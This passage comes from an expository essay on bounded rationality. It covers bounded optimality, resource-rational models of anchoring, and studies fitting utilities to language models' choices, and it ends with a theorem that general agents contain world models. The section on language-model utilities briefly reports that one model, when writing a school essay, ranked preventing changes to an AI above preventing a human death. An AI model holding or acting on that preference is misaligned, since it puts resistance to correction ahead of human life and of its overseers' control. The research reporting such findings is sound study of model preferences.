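Taking 0.1 off both numbers makes the forecaster coherent and improves her score whatever the weather. Taking 0.2 off the second number also makes her coherent, but on average her score gets worse, because that number was already right. Staffel's advice is sound for the first repair, but the forecaster needs to know which repair she is making, and a limited agent also needs time to make it.

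### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They treated an agent as a program running on a particular machine. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program the machine can run would do better on average in the environments it is meant for. The designer therefore looks for the best program rather than the best action in each situation.

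Deadlines show the difference. Suppose parcels move along a belt and a robot has two seconds to send each one to the right chute. It scores 1 for the right chute and 0 for a wrong or late decision. A quick check of the label takes half a second and is right 80 per cent of the time. A fuller comparison takes 1.5 seconds and is right 92 per cent of the time. A complete analysis is right 99.9 per cent of the time but takes six seconds, and by then the parcel went past four seconds ago. These are the average scores on the robot's computer and on two others:

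| Computer | Quick check | Fuller comparison | Complete analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Four times the speed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

The complete analysis gives the best decision for almost every parcel, but it is the worst program to install on the robot's own computer. The best program is different on each of the three computers.

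Now suppose that half of the parcels allow only one second, and the robot cannot tell which. The fuller comparison scores 0.46, because it is late for half of them. A program that runs the quick check first, then replaces its answer with the fuller comparison's if there is time, scores 0.86, more than either method alone.

The robot could calculate how long to think about each parcel, but that calculation would take time too, and so would deciding whether to do it. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer chooses the robot's program beforehand. The program may include some reasoning about how long to think, if that reasoning improves the results enough to justify the time it takes.

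Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, and expected little disagreement. They also claimed that designers can construct programs and prove them boundedly optimal, and supported this with a class of agents for which an efficient method finds the best arrangement. They left their third claim, that bounded optimality usefully defines the field of AI, to be tested over time.

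They also defined a weaker version, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which requires a program to match the best one only on hard enough problems, and only when it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. With the faster machine, a designer does not have to predict the deadline. The program can work on a problem for one second, start again with two seconds, then four, then eight, and always keep its latest answer. If the deadline comes after 20 seconds, it has finished runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it would have finished a run equivalent to 32 seconds on the old one, which is longer than the 20 seconds a program on the old machine could have used if it had known the deadline from the start.

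Bounded optimality satisfies the principle that "ought" implies "can" for the agent, because the machine can run the program by definition. The designer may not be able to find that program, since finding the best program that fits on a computer can be much harder than any problem the agent will face. Which program is best also depends on the environments the designer expects. The dualistic boundary remains, but the definition already includes the machine, so it would be natural to extend the definition to count everything that happens after somebody installs a program, including heat, radiation damage and rivals who read the memory.

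### When thinking has a price

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have applied a similar idea to people. In their method, *resource-rational analysis*, a psychologist states the problem a person has to solve and makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes. The psychologist then works out the best use of those operations and compares it with what people do.

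One of the errors that bounded models of choice are meant to explain is *anchoring*. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

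On the resource-rational account, people start from the anchor and adjust in steps, stopping when another step is not worth the effort. Suppose someone starts 40 points from the answer, each step halves the distance, and each point of error costs a penny. The first four steps save 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 pence. If the effort of each step is worth 3 pence, the best plan is to stop after three steps, leaving an error of 5 points that an observer who ignored the effort would call a bias.

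Critics object that a suitable cost can make any behaviour look optimal. If somebody stops after one step, a cost of 10 to 20 pence per step explains it, and if they stop after two, a cost of 5 to 10 pence does. This complaint is fair if the analysis only fits a cost to behaviour already observed. But the fitted cost can also predict new behaviour. If we triple the penalty for errors, the steps save 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 pence, so the person who stopped after one step should now take two or three. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in 2018 and found that anchoring became weaker when errors cost people more and stronger when time cost them more.

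The constants in van der Waals's equation are credible for the same reason, because a physicist can fit them to some measurements and use them to predict others. But psychologists have more freedom, because they choose the mental operations as well as the costs. If the person in the example still took only one step, a psychologist could keep the account by assuming that later steps correct less than half of the remaining distance.

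### Whether rationality has a simple theory

The best program for the parcel robot depends on its computer and its deadlines, and the best way for a person to think depends on the effort it takes. This variety supports a doubt that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in a 2018 essay, *Realism about Rationality*. Ngo suspected that rationality is more like an organism's fitness than like momentum. Momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity, that applies to comets and billiard balls alike, while fitness depends on many details of the organism's body and surroundings. If he is right, the equations of ideal reasoning that some researchers are looking for may not exist.

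One reply is that fitness has a good mathematical theory too. If carriers of a gene leave 1 per cent more offspring than others, the gene will spread from 1 per cent of a large population to 99 per cent in about 920 generations, whatever the gene does. But this calculation assumes the 1 per cent advantage, and biologists have no equation for predicting which animals will have it. Expected utility theory has the same gap, because it specifies how to combine probabilities and utilities but not how an agent with little time should arrive at them.

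A better reply is that a subject can lack a simple method and still have general limits. No short formula produces the best code for every channel, but Shannon's theorem sets a limit that applies to all codes. Defenders of a theory of rationality could look for similar results that hold for any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside. Ngo's doubt would then apply to the hope for one ideal method of reasoning, but not to every theorem about agents.

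### Whether language models have utilities

Researchers can now test how well expected utility theory describes an artificial system. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose between short descriptions of possible events. There were 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The system saw two at a time and had to name the one it preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders, since a system may favour whichever option comes first. (Labels can cause a similar bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires that two labels for the same option receive the same probability.)

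Mazeika and colleagues then fitted utilities to the answers. They assumed that the utility of each event varies at random around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, so that the system picks x over y with probability

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the system picks the better event 76 per cent of the time.

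The choices of larger systems fitted such utilities better. One test looked for cycles, in which a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest systems' choices did so in under 1 per cent. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the average utilities of the outcomes, as the theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest systems named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life seemed to have about the same utility as ten American lives.

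Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned that last result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their test does not directly contradict the ten-to-one figure. But when a model is forced to choose, a habit of breaking ties in one direction would produce very consistent answers, just as a strong preference would.

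Context also affects the choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same kind of choice to five systems that were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no such task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but in none when it had no writing task.

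Comparing the highest and lowest makes the instability look rather large, since two contexts typically differed by a factor of only about 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that a system may be guessing what a Reddit audience expects rather than changing its preferences. Either way, a utility from one context is a poor guide to exact trade-offs in another, though the broad ranking is much safer to rely on.

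A third group, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), tested the assumption that inconsistent answers are random noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they put four sets of questions to seven systems. In a set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the four sets, the inconsistencies were too regular to be noise around a single ranking.

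They suggest that a system switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time and C, A, B the rest. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each, although every ranking is consistent. This explanation fitted many of the results well, but it cannot account for all of them. In some cases, such as Google's Gemma 3 12B on three of the four sets, one ranking was enough for the best fit, yet that system's answers were too inconsistent for a single ranking with noise.

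*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of Friedman's defence. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven systems and correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices of the same kind. They then gave the systems writing tasks and promised that, if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the system had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no different from chance.

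The systems could have done better work, because work produced under a plain instruction to make an effort won 77 per cent of comparisons. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no cause attached. The fitted utilities therefore describe how these systems choose between descriptions, but not how hard they work. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which preferences matched the advice that systems gave about donations, so the utilities may predict some other behaviour. Researchers have to find out which behaviour case by case, as the economist must with the shop that did not respond to its rival's closure.

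### A theorem about imperfect agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of any agent that can achieve many different goals contain a *world model*, without assuming any axioms of rationality. A world model here means estimates of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem covers an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and any state can be reached from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent may be imperfect, and it has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

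The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will press a worn switch 100 times, and the switch works 70 per cent of the time. The robot chooses beforehand between "the switch works at most k times" and "the switch works more than k times", and succeeds if its choice turns out to be right. Its first action shows which one it chose. A perfect robot picks "more than k" when k is 69 or less and "at most k" when k is 70 or more. An observer can work out from this changeover point that the switch is about 70 per cent reliable, even if that number appears nowhere in the robot's program. An imperfect robot may change over at a slightly different k, so the estimate has an error.

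Richens and colleagues proved a limit on this error. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The limit applies to bad agents as well as good ones:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals | P = 0.5, 10% failure rate | P = 0.5, 50% failure rate | P = 0.5, 90% failure rate | P = 0.01, 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
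| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.005 |

The agent's choices still determine a probability of 50 per cent to within about 7 percentage points when the agent has a failure rate of 90 per cent and goals of up to 1,001 steps. Theorems about ideal agents rarely include such a figure. The proofs about AIXI, for example, concern an agent that chooses perfectly by its own weights, and do not show how much of the result holds for an agent that falls 10 per cent short.

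The theorem also differs from older "as if" results, such as Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anybody who satisfies a set of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility according to some beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that those beliefs may be unrelated to the real world, and that one might even assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities, because an agent without that information could not achieve the goals so often.

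Recovering the probabilities from an agent's choices requires long sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices give no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests. This is encouraging for applications, but real environments have far more than 20 states. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe their whole environment, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information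 for a model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain certain information, not that the agent plans with that information or knows anything in the way a person does. The setting also keeps the dualistic boundary, since the environment can change the state but cannot damage the agent's rule for choosing.

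The error limit is weakest for rare events. If an event's true probability is 0.01, an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate on goals of 101 steps can have an error of 0.015, so its choices may be consistent with the event never happening. If the chance of destruction at each step is one in a million, the limit falls below that probability only when the agent can handle goals of about 2.2 million steps. An agent could therefore be very good at everything people ask of it without the theorem guaranteeing that it has learned anything about that danger.
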